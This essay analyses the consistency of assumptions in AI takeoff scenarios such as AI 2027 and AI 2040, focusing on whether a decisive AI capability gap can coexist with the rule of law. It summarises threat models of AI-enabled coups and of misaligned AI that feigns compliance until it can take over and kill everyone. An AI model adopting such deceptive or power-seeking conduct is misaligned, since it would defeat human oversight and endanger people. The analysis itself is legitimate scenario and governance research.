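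Judges also rule out pairs that are only unlikely. Ritchey's definitions leave room for this because they count "highly improbable" pairs as empirical conflicts but put "unlikely or far-fetched" pairs in the middle grade, and there is no exact line between the two.

A single verdict of this kind can remove much of the table. The Norwegian analysts ruled out a state taking military control of the whole country because they thought only Russia might try, and they judged that it lacked the capacity then and for the foreseeable future. Johansen assumes that regime change requires full control of the territory, so this verdict also ruled out every configuration with regime change as the attacker's goal, a quarter of the table. The judgement may have been right, but it was a forecast about one country's forces in a study meant to cover every external threat. Johansen recommends changing individual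 verdicts to see how the result changes, and pairs ruled out as improbable are good candidates for this test.

In the running example, "one government" with an obeyed cap should be rated no worse than "strained", because the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A judge who feels certain that a government in control of the leading AI would never let foreign inspectors in may rule the pair out, which would wrongly remove 5 of the remaining 45 configurations.

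The last error is to present a preference as an impossibility. Ritchey doesn't want judges to pass off ideology as evidence, or to make dubious factual claims when they should openly state an ethical objection. A judge might write that no government would allow a single company to gain a decisive lead over it. If the judge means that no government *should* allow it, the verdict is normative and the pair stays in. Ruling it out would remove three of the 45 configurations. In all three, a company could overpower its own government and the rule of law has broken down, so a ministry preparing for AI needs to consider them.

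## Can a decisive capability gap coexist with the rule of law?

In the court story, a company that could overpower everyone obeys an order to switch off its AI. People who disagree about whether this makes sense often have different AI leaders in mind. One may be thinking of a country whose AI could defeat any foreign army, an advantage that need not weaken that country's own courts. Another may be thinking of a company whose AI could defeat the police who enforce court orders.

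### Who leads whom

To test this pair properly, the checker should split the running example's "decisive" state into four:

- A state leads foreign states. Its AI could defeat any foreign military.
- A company leads its own government, as in the court story.
- A faction leads the rest of its government. For example, a president and a few advisers control AI that the legislature, the courts and most of the army could not resist.
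- AI systems lead people in general, and nobody can correct them or switch them off. This version needs "nobody" as a fourth holder of the leading AI.

The rule of law in the table refers to the leading country, so the question for each gap is whether anyone inside that country could still make the leader obey a court. A scenario may contain several of these gaps, and they may differ in size.

### Why the powerful obey courts

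Courts have no troops, and Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will". Any government with an army could arrest the judges on its highest court, yet many governments obey the court's rulings. Anyone who claims that a decisive capability gap cannot coexist with the rule of law therefore has to explain what AI would change.

The usual explanation is that the law constrains powerful people only if others can penalize them for breaking it, and that many people now can. A president who wants to defy a court needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk to the press. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that seizing power has required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could replace them.

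*AI 2027* describes two ways someone could use AI to seize power. In a military coup, AI-controlled drones and robots become stronger than the human army, so it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. If the AI controlling the machines is loyal to one person, so is the whole force. In the political route, which needs fewer weapons, an executive replaces subordinates with loyal AI systems, gets better strategic advice than any rival, and eventually wins elections that AI has faked or swayed. Afterwards, the new ruler can replace even the loyalists who helped.

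AI could also weaken the law's power to coordinate people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites scholars who think law mainly serves to let people with competing interests settle on the same peaceful course. When a court publicly rules that the president has broken the law, thousands of officials learn of it at once, so each can refuse an order and expect others to refuse too. If AI can do those officials' work, the president loses little when they all refuse.

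This argument is sound only if the leader has a decisive gap and has also stopped depending on people, which may happen later. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing the chief executive of the leading company, OpenBrain, but backs down after intense protests from employees. By then AI systems are doing most of the company's research. A month later, several powerful people think about seizing control but hold back, partly because their allies might betray them. The story is fiction and can't show that real employees or plotters would behave this way, but it describes a situation in which a few people have extraordinary AI and still depend on others.

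Plotters could also lose power to the AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. They would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, to take power for itself. This gives a leader good reason for caution, but only if the leader doubts the AI.

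### The Manhattan Trap

An argument by Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, connects a lead over foreign states to danger at home. They are replying to people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow. The part that concerns domestic politics runs roughly like this:

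1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first.
3. The few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.
4. Liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

The first two are the racers' assumptions. Katzke and Futerman say the first holds only if superintelligence undermines nuclear deterrence and military capability jumps suddenly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual rise. The second matters mainly for their other arguments, such as their argument that a race could start a war.

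The weak point is the step from the first claim to the third. The American armed forces could already defeat any opponent inside the United States, yet American courts still work. Power over foreigners becomes power over fellow citizens only if a small group can direct it and the people or machines carrying out its orders would act against the country's own institutions.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would push the project to work fast and in secret, which favours control by a small group. They also argue that a superintelligence useful in war would have to act autonomously, so there might be no soldiers to refuse an order. These are plausible predictions about a race, but they don't follow from the assumption that superintelligence wins wars. For example, a country might require the legislature, the military command and a court to jointly approve certain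 uses of the system. Katzke and Futerman write that a superintelligence would need constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, though they doubt a race would leave time to work them out.

They claim only that a successful coup would be far more likely and that democracy would be unlikely to survive. If they are right, a scenario with a decisive lead abroad and working courts at home needs a good explanation, but a checker can't reject it on these grounds alone.

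The first premise is disputed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not provide a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one, so even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not test an operation as complicated as a disarming strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

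If Fearon is right, no state is likely to gain a decisive lead over *all* foreign states. That would do little to protect domestic courts, because a government can threaten a foreign state with nuclear weapons but can hardly use the same threat against a company in its own capital. A company or faction could therefore become dominant at home while foreign nuclear powers remained safe from attack, and Katzke and Futerman's worry about democracy could come true even if their first premise is false.

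### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Between August 1945 and the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its courts and elections kept functioning. In February 1946, in *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*, the Supreme Court ruled that the army had unlawfully tried civilians in military courts in wartime Hawaii. That November, President Truman's Democrats lost both houses of Congress, and the Republicans took control in January. Congress also moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission.

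This shows that a government can have a uniquely powerful weapon and still lose in its own courts. But the monopoly may not have been decisive even abroad. The United States had only a few bombs for most of those years, and the monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. A checker using the table's categories would probably classify the lead as large.

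Atomic bombs are also of little use for ruling a country. They can't be used to arrest people, count votes or run a ministry, and the government needed scientists, mechanics and air crews to use them. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that nuclear weapons require "humans in the loop", whereas a superintelligence could act by itself. AI that could run a foreign occupation could probably also run a domestic one.

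The comparison therefore supports the pair only where a state leads foreign states. No company or faction had its own bomb in those years. A more recent case involves an AI company, though one with a narrow lead at most. In 2026 Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. By November it had won against one such designation and lost against another, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic had no means of overpowering the government, so the case doesn't show how a company with such means would behave.

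### Whether the leader gains by keeping bargains

A leader may obey the law because it would lose more by fighting. Salib and Goldstein develop this idea for relations between people and AI systems. They propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that these systems have more to gain from trade than from an attack. Much of their reasoning applies to any strong party that deals with a weaker one.

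The argument begins with two equal sides that compete for the same resources. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the fight destroys 20 percent of the resources. Each side can therefore expect a fight to yield 40 percent of the original total on average. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both than fighting.

The same arithmetic works for unequal sides. If the leader wins with probability *p* and the fight destroys a share *d* of the resources, the leader can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and the weaker side (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so there is always something to bargain over as long as the fight would destroy something. The weaker side's share can be very small, however:

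| Leader's chance of winning | Share a fight destroys | Leader expects from fighting | Weaker side expects from fighting | Most the weaker side could get by bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 4% | 24% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

The best argument that a decisive gap can coexist with the rule of law is that the running example defines the gap only in terms of *p*. The definition requires that the leader could win, but not that it could do so without heavy losses. The company in the court story might be sure of beating the government and still prefer to switch its system off until the trial, because a fight would wreck its data centres and drive away its staff and customers. It also might not be sure of winning, because it couldn't rehearse a takeover, just as Fearon's attacker couldn't rehearse a disarming strike. Better AI advice would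 weaken this second reason to comply, and in *AI 2027* the leaders' AI might be able to tell them which strategies have an extremely low risk of failure.

Trade gives the leader another reason for restraint. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI system that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason. This works only if its scarcest resource is something people don't need. An AI short of chips could pay people to maintain its servers, but one short of energy would compete with people for the energy that keeps them alive. Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would then be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

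They also acknowledge that people and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract in which each promised never to disempower the other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. An arbitrarily powerful AI would lose nothing by fighting and gain nothing from trade, so no cooperation would be possible. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, with weapons so fast that people could not even destroy resources in revenge. They suggest deliberately making a fight more damaging, for instance with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips. A government could prepare something similar against a company.

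None of this amounts to the rule of law, though, which also requires the leader to obey orders that seriously harm its interests. A leader that obeys because it would lose more by fighting will stop obeying when it would lose more by complying. It may tolerate an order to switch off a system for a few months but not one to break up the company or hand over the system for good. A court that knew where the limit was might avoid issuing an order that would test it, so the country could have an unbroken record of compliance for years even though its courts no longer dared to rule against the leader. A checker should ask whether the scenario includes an order that the leader would really have wanted to defy.

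### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*AI 2027* suggests that if AI replaces the soldiers and clerks who might have refused an unlawful order, the AI could refuse it instead. If developers can make AI systems loyal to particular people, they can very likely make them loyal to the law. Developers could test military systems extensively to make sure the systems wouldn't help with a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, a system could follow its best interpretation of the law, or stay out of the dispute and leave it to human soldiers.

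But the people who train the AI may be the ones it is supposed to refuse. *AI 2027* gives the example of a chief executive who orders the company's AI to make the next generation secretly obey the chief executive alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so an AI trained only to follow the law might do it. They propose that AI systems doing research be trained to refuse to help secretly change the goals of later systems.

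If a company's AI would refuse to attack the government, and the company could not train that refusal away, the company could not use its AI to overpower the government. Its lead would therefore not be decisive under the table's definition. If the company could train the refusal away, its lead would be decisive, and the courts would again depend on the company's restraint. Building AI that refuses unlawful orders is thus a way for a company to avoid having a decisive lead over its government, but it doesn't explain how such a lead could coexist with the rule of law.

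A state could have a decisive lead over foreign states without anyone in it having one at home. Its AI could fight a foreign army on lawful orders but refuse to move against the state's own courts.

### The time it takes to build an army

Even a superhuman AI needs people or machines to act in the physical world, and building machines takes time. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the United States makes about a million cars a month, and estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In their slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and in May the robot army has better technology than human armies but is still much smaller. Until such an army is large enough, the leader has to rely on people who may refuse to cooperate.

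The delay doesn't protect the courts for long if the factories keep running, and a leader who takes the political route may not need many robots. But the delay could still explain the court story, where the order came only two months after the takeoff ended. A checker can ask the author whether the company could have defeated the government by then or would have needed another year to build the machines. If it needed another year, the November entry should be "large", which removes the contradiction.

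### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in the more hopeful one a small group controls superintelligence while elections continue. In October 2027 the US government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which votes 6 to 4 to slow down after researchers find signs that the company's best AI is working against them. In November the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, giving it half the world's supply. The Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full Committee has to approve changes to the AI's goals, and every member can read everyone else's conversations with it.

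The 2028 election takes place. The Committee contains several of the President's allies and few supporters of the opposition, but it gives both major parties the same access to AI advice. Some members do this out of principle, and others because a colleague might expose them if they didn't. The Vice President, who trailed badly in March, wins easily in November. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the election "mostly fair".

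The scenario mentions courts only in passing, when Committee members expect that Congress, the public and the courts would object if the Committee decided who won elections. No court orders the Committee to act against its wishes. A checker should therefore record that elections continue, but leave open whether the rule of law does.

This ending also shows why the checker needs to record who leads whom. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and its Chinese rival's 150-fold, and China is hinting at nuclear war. The United States can't simply overpower China, so a table with a single entry for the gap would not list it as "decisive". The Committee's position at home is much stronger. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Congress "couldn't do much" if all the AI systems opposed it. Around 2030, the American and Chinese systems together bring down China's government in a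 bloodless coup, so the AI is certainly capable of toppling a government.

The ending avoids contradiction because nobody can turn all the AI systems against Congress as long as the Committee's members disagree and can expose one another. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say the Committee must eventually either give up its power or use AI to subvert democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. AI 2027's *Summary* gives the ending the heading "OpenBrain Committee Takeover", so someone who read only the *Summary* might wrongly record that the rule of law had already broken down.

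Competition might provide a different check. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind. A government that could call on a rival's AI would have some way to enforce an order against OpenBrain, unless AI was improving so fast that a month's lead was decisive. In the slowdown ending, the President has shut such rivals down.

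### When AI systems have the lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race also make people more likely to lose control of AI. An advantage over every other military and every other AI probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the AI that results. Competition also draws researchers away from that work. And an AI able to defeat the world's armies would also threaten the country that built it.

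In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI goes along with its developers until it has enough robots, and then kills everyone. Earlier in the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as necessary. Human institutions might appear to work normally until shortly before the end. The running example defines the rule of law by compliance over the past 12 months, so its definition would miss the problem. For this version of the pair, the checker also has to ask what the AI would do once nobody could stop it.

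The AI might still obey the law if its developers succeeded in giving it that goal. Courts would still decide cases and everyone would obey them, but only because the AI allowed it. Katzke and Futerman say that if nothing could effectively limit a superintelligence, the best case might be "enlightened despotism". The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time.

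Under that standard, the rule of law requires that someone could enforce the law against the powerful. This makes the conflict formal, because the two assumptions can't both hold wherever a company, a faction or an AI system could overpower everyone who might enforce the law. The running example uses a less demanding definition because an observer has to be able to check it. Both definitions are reasonable, but a checker has to choose one before grading the pair.

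### The verdicts

Under the running example's definition, a decisive gap and a functioning rule of law can coexist in every version of the pair. The nine configurations that combine them therefore stay in the table, which leaves 54 configurations. The stricter definition doesn't automatically remove all nine, because in three of them a single government holds the leading AI and may have a decisive lead only over foreign states.

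A grade of "strained" means the scenario's author needs to give the reader an explanation. For the court story, the author could add a sentence about what the company would lose by defying the order. The last column of the table lists what each explanation must resolve.

| Who leads whom | Grade | Type of conflict | Third fact on which the verdict depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state over foreign states | Fits | None | Whether people or institutions at home can stop the government from using the AI against its own courts |
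| A company over its own government | Strained | Empirical | Whether defying even a very costly order would cost the company more than obeying it |
| A faction over the rest of its government | Strained | Empirical | Whether members of the faction can block or expose one another |
| AI systems over people | Strained | Empirical | Whether the AI systems would keep to the law when nobody could make them |

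## Other doubtful pairs in published takeoff scenarios

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several of the scenario's assumptions look hard to combine. Members of the project have publicly answered many of their critics.

The scenario recommends a course of action, so part of it is deliberately hopeful. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the scenario makes only good choices, while other governments act as the project thinks they really would, even if they would try to thwart the United States. Richard Ngo, whom the project paid to criticise drafts, complains in *Selective Optimism* that readers can't tell which parts the project wants and which it included for realism.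 The AI blogger Zvi says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many readers had the same trouble.

A checker should note whether each claim is a hope or a prediction. An unusually wise American president may be improbable, but assuming one isn't a contradiction. But China's behaviour has to make sense given its interests, because the project claims that it does.

### Distrust and an obeyed deal

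The two governments deeply distrust each other, yet they keep to the deal for about ten years. The project argues that the deal doesn't need trust. The governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and trained a military AI on them, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Each country could also destroy the other's computing hardware, but it would lose its own. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

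Inspection deals with cheating, and the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that parties who distrust each other can still keep a deal. But a deal can also fail because the parties want different things from it, and inspectors can't do much about that.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that the scenario explains at length how each country would see what the other was doing, but hardly explains how they would agree on what to allow. When governments disagree about a training method, the outcome depends on their bargaining power. If bargaining fails, their last resort is to destroy the computers on which both economies run. The critic adds that in nuclear deterrence, radar shows whether anyone has launched a missile, but no instrument can show that an AI takeoff has begun, so governments would have to rely on experts who notoriously disagree.

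Kokotajlo replies that the project debated how much structure to prescribe and would welcome a better procedure. He adds that even a loose arrangement is a significant improvement on the present. That is a fair defence of the recommendation, but the story doesn't explain how the deal survives its first serious dispute.

It's also unclear whether both the United States and China would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, members of the AI Futures Project answer that China would agree because it is behind and its position gets worse as AI improves. The critic who asked about disputes doubts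 that China will stay behind, or that its leaders would see a lead of several months as a mortal threat. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more.

Zvi suspects that no terms would satisfy both sides if China insists on equality and the United States insists on staying ahead. But he notes that peace treaties often involve concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed.

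The deal then has to last. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the United States let lapse in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The project plans for this risk by trying to achieve its goals for the deal within a decade or two.

The pair is strained, and the conflict is empirical because it depends on whether both governments still prefer the deal to a race each time they disagree. Adding a rule for disagreements would repair it. In the scenario, both countries already raise a limit on AI capabilities together, so the deal could keep the limit where it is until both agree to raise it, and no one would need a tie-breaking vote. However, either country could stall, and one with a hidden project would benefit because its rival's lead would stop growing while they argued.

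### A slowdown and five centuries of progress

Ngo quotes a line from the scenario about "five centuries in five years" of progress after the slowdown begins. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Progress can be much slower than that one-year pace and still much faster than today's, so the line doesn't formally conflict with a slowdown.

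A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The project presumably means 200-fold, or about 70 percent a year. Rodriguez and Cox write of economic growth "roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that the economy doubles rather than its growth rate. An economy that doubled every year for ten years would become 1,024 times as large, so if both figures are right, the doubling can cover only part of the decade.

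Such rapid progress in everything else is harder to reconcile with AI staying at human level. In Alexander's account, the two countries stop raising the limit in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Millions to billions of copies then cure diseases and work out how to make more advanced AI safe. A commenter on Zvi's article argues that so much expert labour would produce superintelligence within a few years.

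The project relies partly on a rule that companies must publish their AI research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says this would remove much of the commercial incentive to look for better algorithms, which is an effect the project wants. Regulators would also ban the most dangerous research. But publication would make each discovery available to everyone, including anyone running a hidden project. Alexander lists the related danger that chips and algorithms may improve until university-scale hardware can train a dangerous system.

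This pair is also empirically doubtful, because it requires that billions of AI experts can work on medicine and AI safety for years without making AI much more capable. A checker could split "progress" into two parameters, one for AI and one for everything else, and ask which kinds of research stop and how inspectors would recognise them.

The scenario could also project less progress. Ngo doubts that even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible want five centuries of progress in five years. Zvi thinks the plan would still work with much smaller economic effects, so it probably doesn't depend on that number.

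### A race abroad and calm politics at home

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most Americans want their government to negotiate with China. The leading company's executives ask the President why they should stop while they are winning, and the race continues. The public's worry has little effect on policy.

Ngo argues against this combination in the critique of *AI 2040*, on the grounds that AI would upset politics in both the United States and China long before superintelligence. Republicans, after a decade of conflict over social media censorship, would fear AI that their opponents could use against them. Democrats would fear the power of technology entrepreneurs. China's leaders would worry about their control over the population. Ngo expects these concerns to make both governments cautious, and sees no strong reason why fear of a foreign rival would outweigh them.

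Ngo uses the Cold War as a historical example. The United States could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union if it had been united, but conflicts over civil rights and the Vietnam War divided it. It competed hardest in space, where doing so did not require it to reorganise its economy and culture.

A review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine* also raises a doubt about the scenario's foreign policy. Great powers generally want a stable balance of power, and the reviewer thinks their leaders would be frightened, not jubilant, at the prospect of AI undermining nuclear deterrence.

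Zvi answers that the two countries don't trust each other, that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, and that most readers would find a scenario that ignored this unrealistic. That is mainly a point about how readers would react, but Zvi also separates two things that people call a race. In the current one, companies push ahead as fast as they can, the American government tries to deny China chips, and opponents of any restraint say it would mean losing to China. The other is a race that the government plans and runs itself, and Zvi agrees with Ngo that this is unlikely any time soon.

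Ngo's argument is much stronger against a government-run race than against a race between companies. A cautious government can still fail to restrain its companies, for example because the legislature is too divided to pass a law, so domestic conflict might even prolong the race.

Upheaval at home also might not make governments more cautious. Ngo accepts that AI could make China's government more secure by helping with surveillance and censorship. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement expects American politicians to compete for voters who dislike AI companies, and thinks a promise to take over the companies would beat any subtler policy. A government that kept this promise would control the most advanced AI, but would not necessarily slow it down.

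If the takeoff is fast and secret, a race led by companies is consistent with politics that AI has barely affected. Ngo's argument only works if people have enough time to notice what AI is doing, organise and change policy. In *AI 2027*, even parts of the US government don't know how far AI has come until a whistleblower talks to the *New York Times*, and by then little time is left. The two assumptions are harder to reconcile in a gradual takeoff, because AI would put many people out of work or frighten them while the race was still going on.

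*AI 2040* mostly avoids the problem, since AI is the dominant issue in its 2028 presidential election. An author who combines a race with calm politics should say when the public first becomes alarmed and how long the takeoff will continue after that. If the author doesn't know, it would be better to write two scenarios, one where the alarm comes early enough to change policy and one where it comes too late.

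### A lead of months and a decisive gap

In the exchange about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo says that a gap of a few months "could be fatal" to China. The reviewer of *AI 2027* finds two assumptions behind claims like this one, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a very small lead before AI takes over AI research becomes a very large lead afterwards. The second is that the large lead is decisive.

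Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the first. If some measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, and the runner-up follows the same path some months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks AI can handle by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's figure was seven months when the *Inference Magazine* reviewer was writing.

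| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 8-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.6 months (hypothetical) | 1.8 times | 4.7 times | 10 times |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 8 times | 256 times | 4,096 times |

The table includes an eight-month column because the critic of the *AI 2040* deal puts the American lead over China at about eight months. The smaller ratios look less dramatic when converted to hours. If the leader's AI can handle 20-hour tasks and that length doubles every 3.6 months, the AI of a developer three months behind could handle tasks of about 11 hours, and that of a developer a year behind could handle tasks of about two hours.

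If the doubling time stays constant, a fixed lag gives a fixed ratio, however long the race lasts. For a three-month lead to grow, either the doubling time has to shrink or the leader has to improve faster than the runner-up. In Alexander's example of unequal growth, if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years.

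*AI 2027* assumes that by September 2027 AI has made research 50 times as fast, so three months contain as much progress as 12.5 years at the old pace. The reviewer doubts such multipliers because new ideas have to be tested in experiments, and computing power already limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Once AI can do any coding task as well as the best engineers, *AI 2027* assumes research is five times as fast, while the reviewer expects it to be 1.2 to 3 times as fast. At three times the old pace, a three-month lead equals nine months of ordinary research.

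Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show that a developer whose AI handles tasks ten times as long is ten times as powerful. METR's figure measures only the length of software tasks that a model finishes half the time. It doesn't measure how many copies of the model a developer can run, how often those copies fail at something that has to work the first time, or what they can do without machines.

Power may also depend on thresholds. If an attack on a nuclear arsenal requires an ability that neither side has, a factor of ten makes no difference, but a factor of 1.8 might be enough if only the leader has just acquired that ability. The runner-up may also have other strengths. The critic of the *AI 2040* deal lists fields in which China is ahead of the United States, including electricity, industrial robots, batteries and mid-range drones, several of which would matter in a war.

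A lead of months can be decisive, but pairing such a short lead with a decisive advantage is doubtful until the author explains how the leader gets from one to the other. The leader has to turn its better AI into an advantage the runner-up can't overcome before the runner-up's AI is good enough to stop it. With a three-month lead, a plan that needs a year to build robots is too slow, unless the leader can sabotage the runner-up's project in the meantime. The author can fix this by saying what the leader does in those three months and checking that there is time for it.

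### Full automation and secure property

In *AI 2040*, only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which in Alexander's account rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents in 2033, running continuously at 20 times human speed. That is equivalent to about five billion people working 40-hour weeks.

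People who don't work can't strike, and a government that gets its revenue from machines doesn't need their taxes. They may still have a legal right to payments, but the scenario has to explain why whoever controls the machines would keep paying them.

Alexander's main answer is that AI creates a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. For about 340 million Americans, the 2035 payments come to $544 trillion a year, or roughly 18 times what the country produces today. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth could reach even 50 percent in 2032. Krier thinks the project moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that companies can rely on and legally use in place of workers. Slower growth would make the dividend smaller but wouldn't make the scenario contradictory. Even if the people in control could easily afford the payments, they might choose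 to spend the money on something else.

A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the people carrying out any such plan would always gain by switching to a version that is identical except that they keep the power for themselves. Kokotajlo replies that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are far less dangerous than one dictator. This is a good reason to prefer the plan to a race. But dividing power among several governments does less to protect the dividend, since governments that watch each other's data centres need not care how each treats its own citizens.

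"Property rights hold" is also too vague for a table. Krier objects that Plan A itself weakens property rights by requiring companies to publish their algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that this would sharply cut AI companies' profits, at least at first, compared with an unrestricted race. Shares and houses might be safe in the scenario while trade secrets are not, so the checker should record whose property is secure and what kind.

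Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares several ways to give people more control over the wealth that machines produce. A basic income gives them the least control. They have more if they own shares, either individually or through a public investment fund that votes on their behalf. In an extreme version, each citizen legally owns some valuable equipment and has a kill switch for it, so anyone who stopped the payments would risk losing the equipment. The deal between the United States and China relies on the same kind of threat. The threat works only while nobody can disable the switches or easily replace the equipment.

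Until 2040, people keep the AI systems in guarded data centres, so human courts and police can in principle still protect property. In 2040, once people are confident that the systems share their goals, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments go on making policy. Zvi notes that people have no leverage after this point. Yet the project has also worked out how people might bid for galaxies at auction, which assumes that property survives the handover.

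The two assumptions are hard to reconcile on empirical grounds both before and after the handover in 2040. Before the handover, their compatibility depends on whether citizens could do anything to a government or company that stopped paying them. Afterwards, it depends on whether the AI systems want people to keep what they own, as in the case where AI systems had the decisive lead over people. The author should therefore give the two periods separate columns and state what protects property in each.

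### Repairing a doubtful pair

Authors can repair a pair in five ways, and it makes sense to try the ones that change the story least before the others.

- Date the change. This works when both claims are true but at different times, as with courts that function in 2028 and fail in 2030.
- Name the mechanism. A strained pair often lacks only a reason, such as what a company would lose by defying a court. The reason then counts as one more assumption, which lowers the scenario's probability.
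- Split the scenario in two. This suits pairs whose verdict depends on something nobody knows yet, such as the speed of takeoff. It doubles the work for planners, so it's worth doing only if they would prepare differently for the two versions.
- Weaken an assumption. The author can replace a decisive gap with a large one, or centuries of progress with decades, if the plot still works.
- Drop an assumption. This may be the only way out of a formal conflict if the author doesn't want to change a definition. It is also a normal part of writing a scenario. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's members say they often had ideas that they liked but that turned out to be inconsistent with another part of the plan, so they had to choose.

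A checker should disclose these changes. An author may have meant the original pair as written and prefer to defend it. If a scenario passes only after the checker changes it, the published version failed the check.

Each repair also needs its own check, because it can conflict with another assumption. For example, the rule proposed for the US-China deal settles disputes by leaving the limit on AI unchanged, but the plan also needs that limit to rise quickly enough for the two countries to finish their work before the deal falls apart. In the running example, a new state for the capability gap requires nine more judgements, one for each state of the other four parameters.

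## Testing all the assumptions together

Suppose a scenario assumes that a company's AI could overpower anyone without comparable AI, that the company's home government enforces the law against it, and that this government has no comparable AI. Comparing these assumptions two at a time won't reveal a problem. The government can enforce the law against such a powerful company if it has equally good AI. It can enforce the law without comparable AI if companies are only slightly ahead. And the company can be powerful enough to overpower a government without comparable AI if nobody enforces the law against it. But all three assumptions can hardly be true together unless the company has its own reasons to comply.

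Judging triples of states would catch this conflict, but it takes far more work. The running example has 57 pairs of states and 134 triples. A table of nine parameters with four states each has 576 pairs and 5,376 triples. Judging triples would also miss conflicts that appear only when four assumptions are combined.

Checking assumptions in pairs can also miss effects that add up. A fast takeoff might make it a little harder for courts to function, and so might a decisive gap, a frightened public and a weak legislature. None of these alone would justify ruling out functioning courts, but all four together might.

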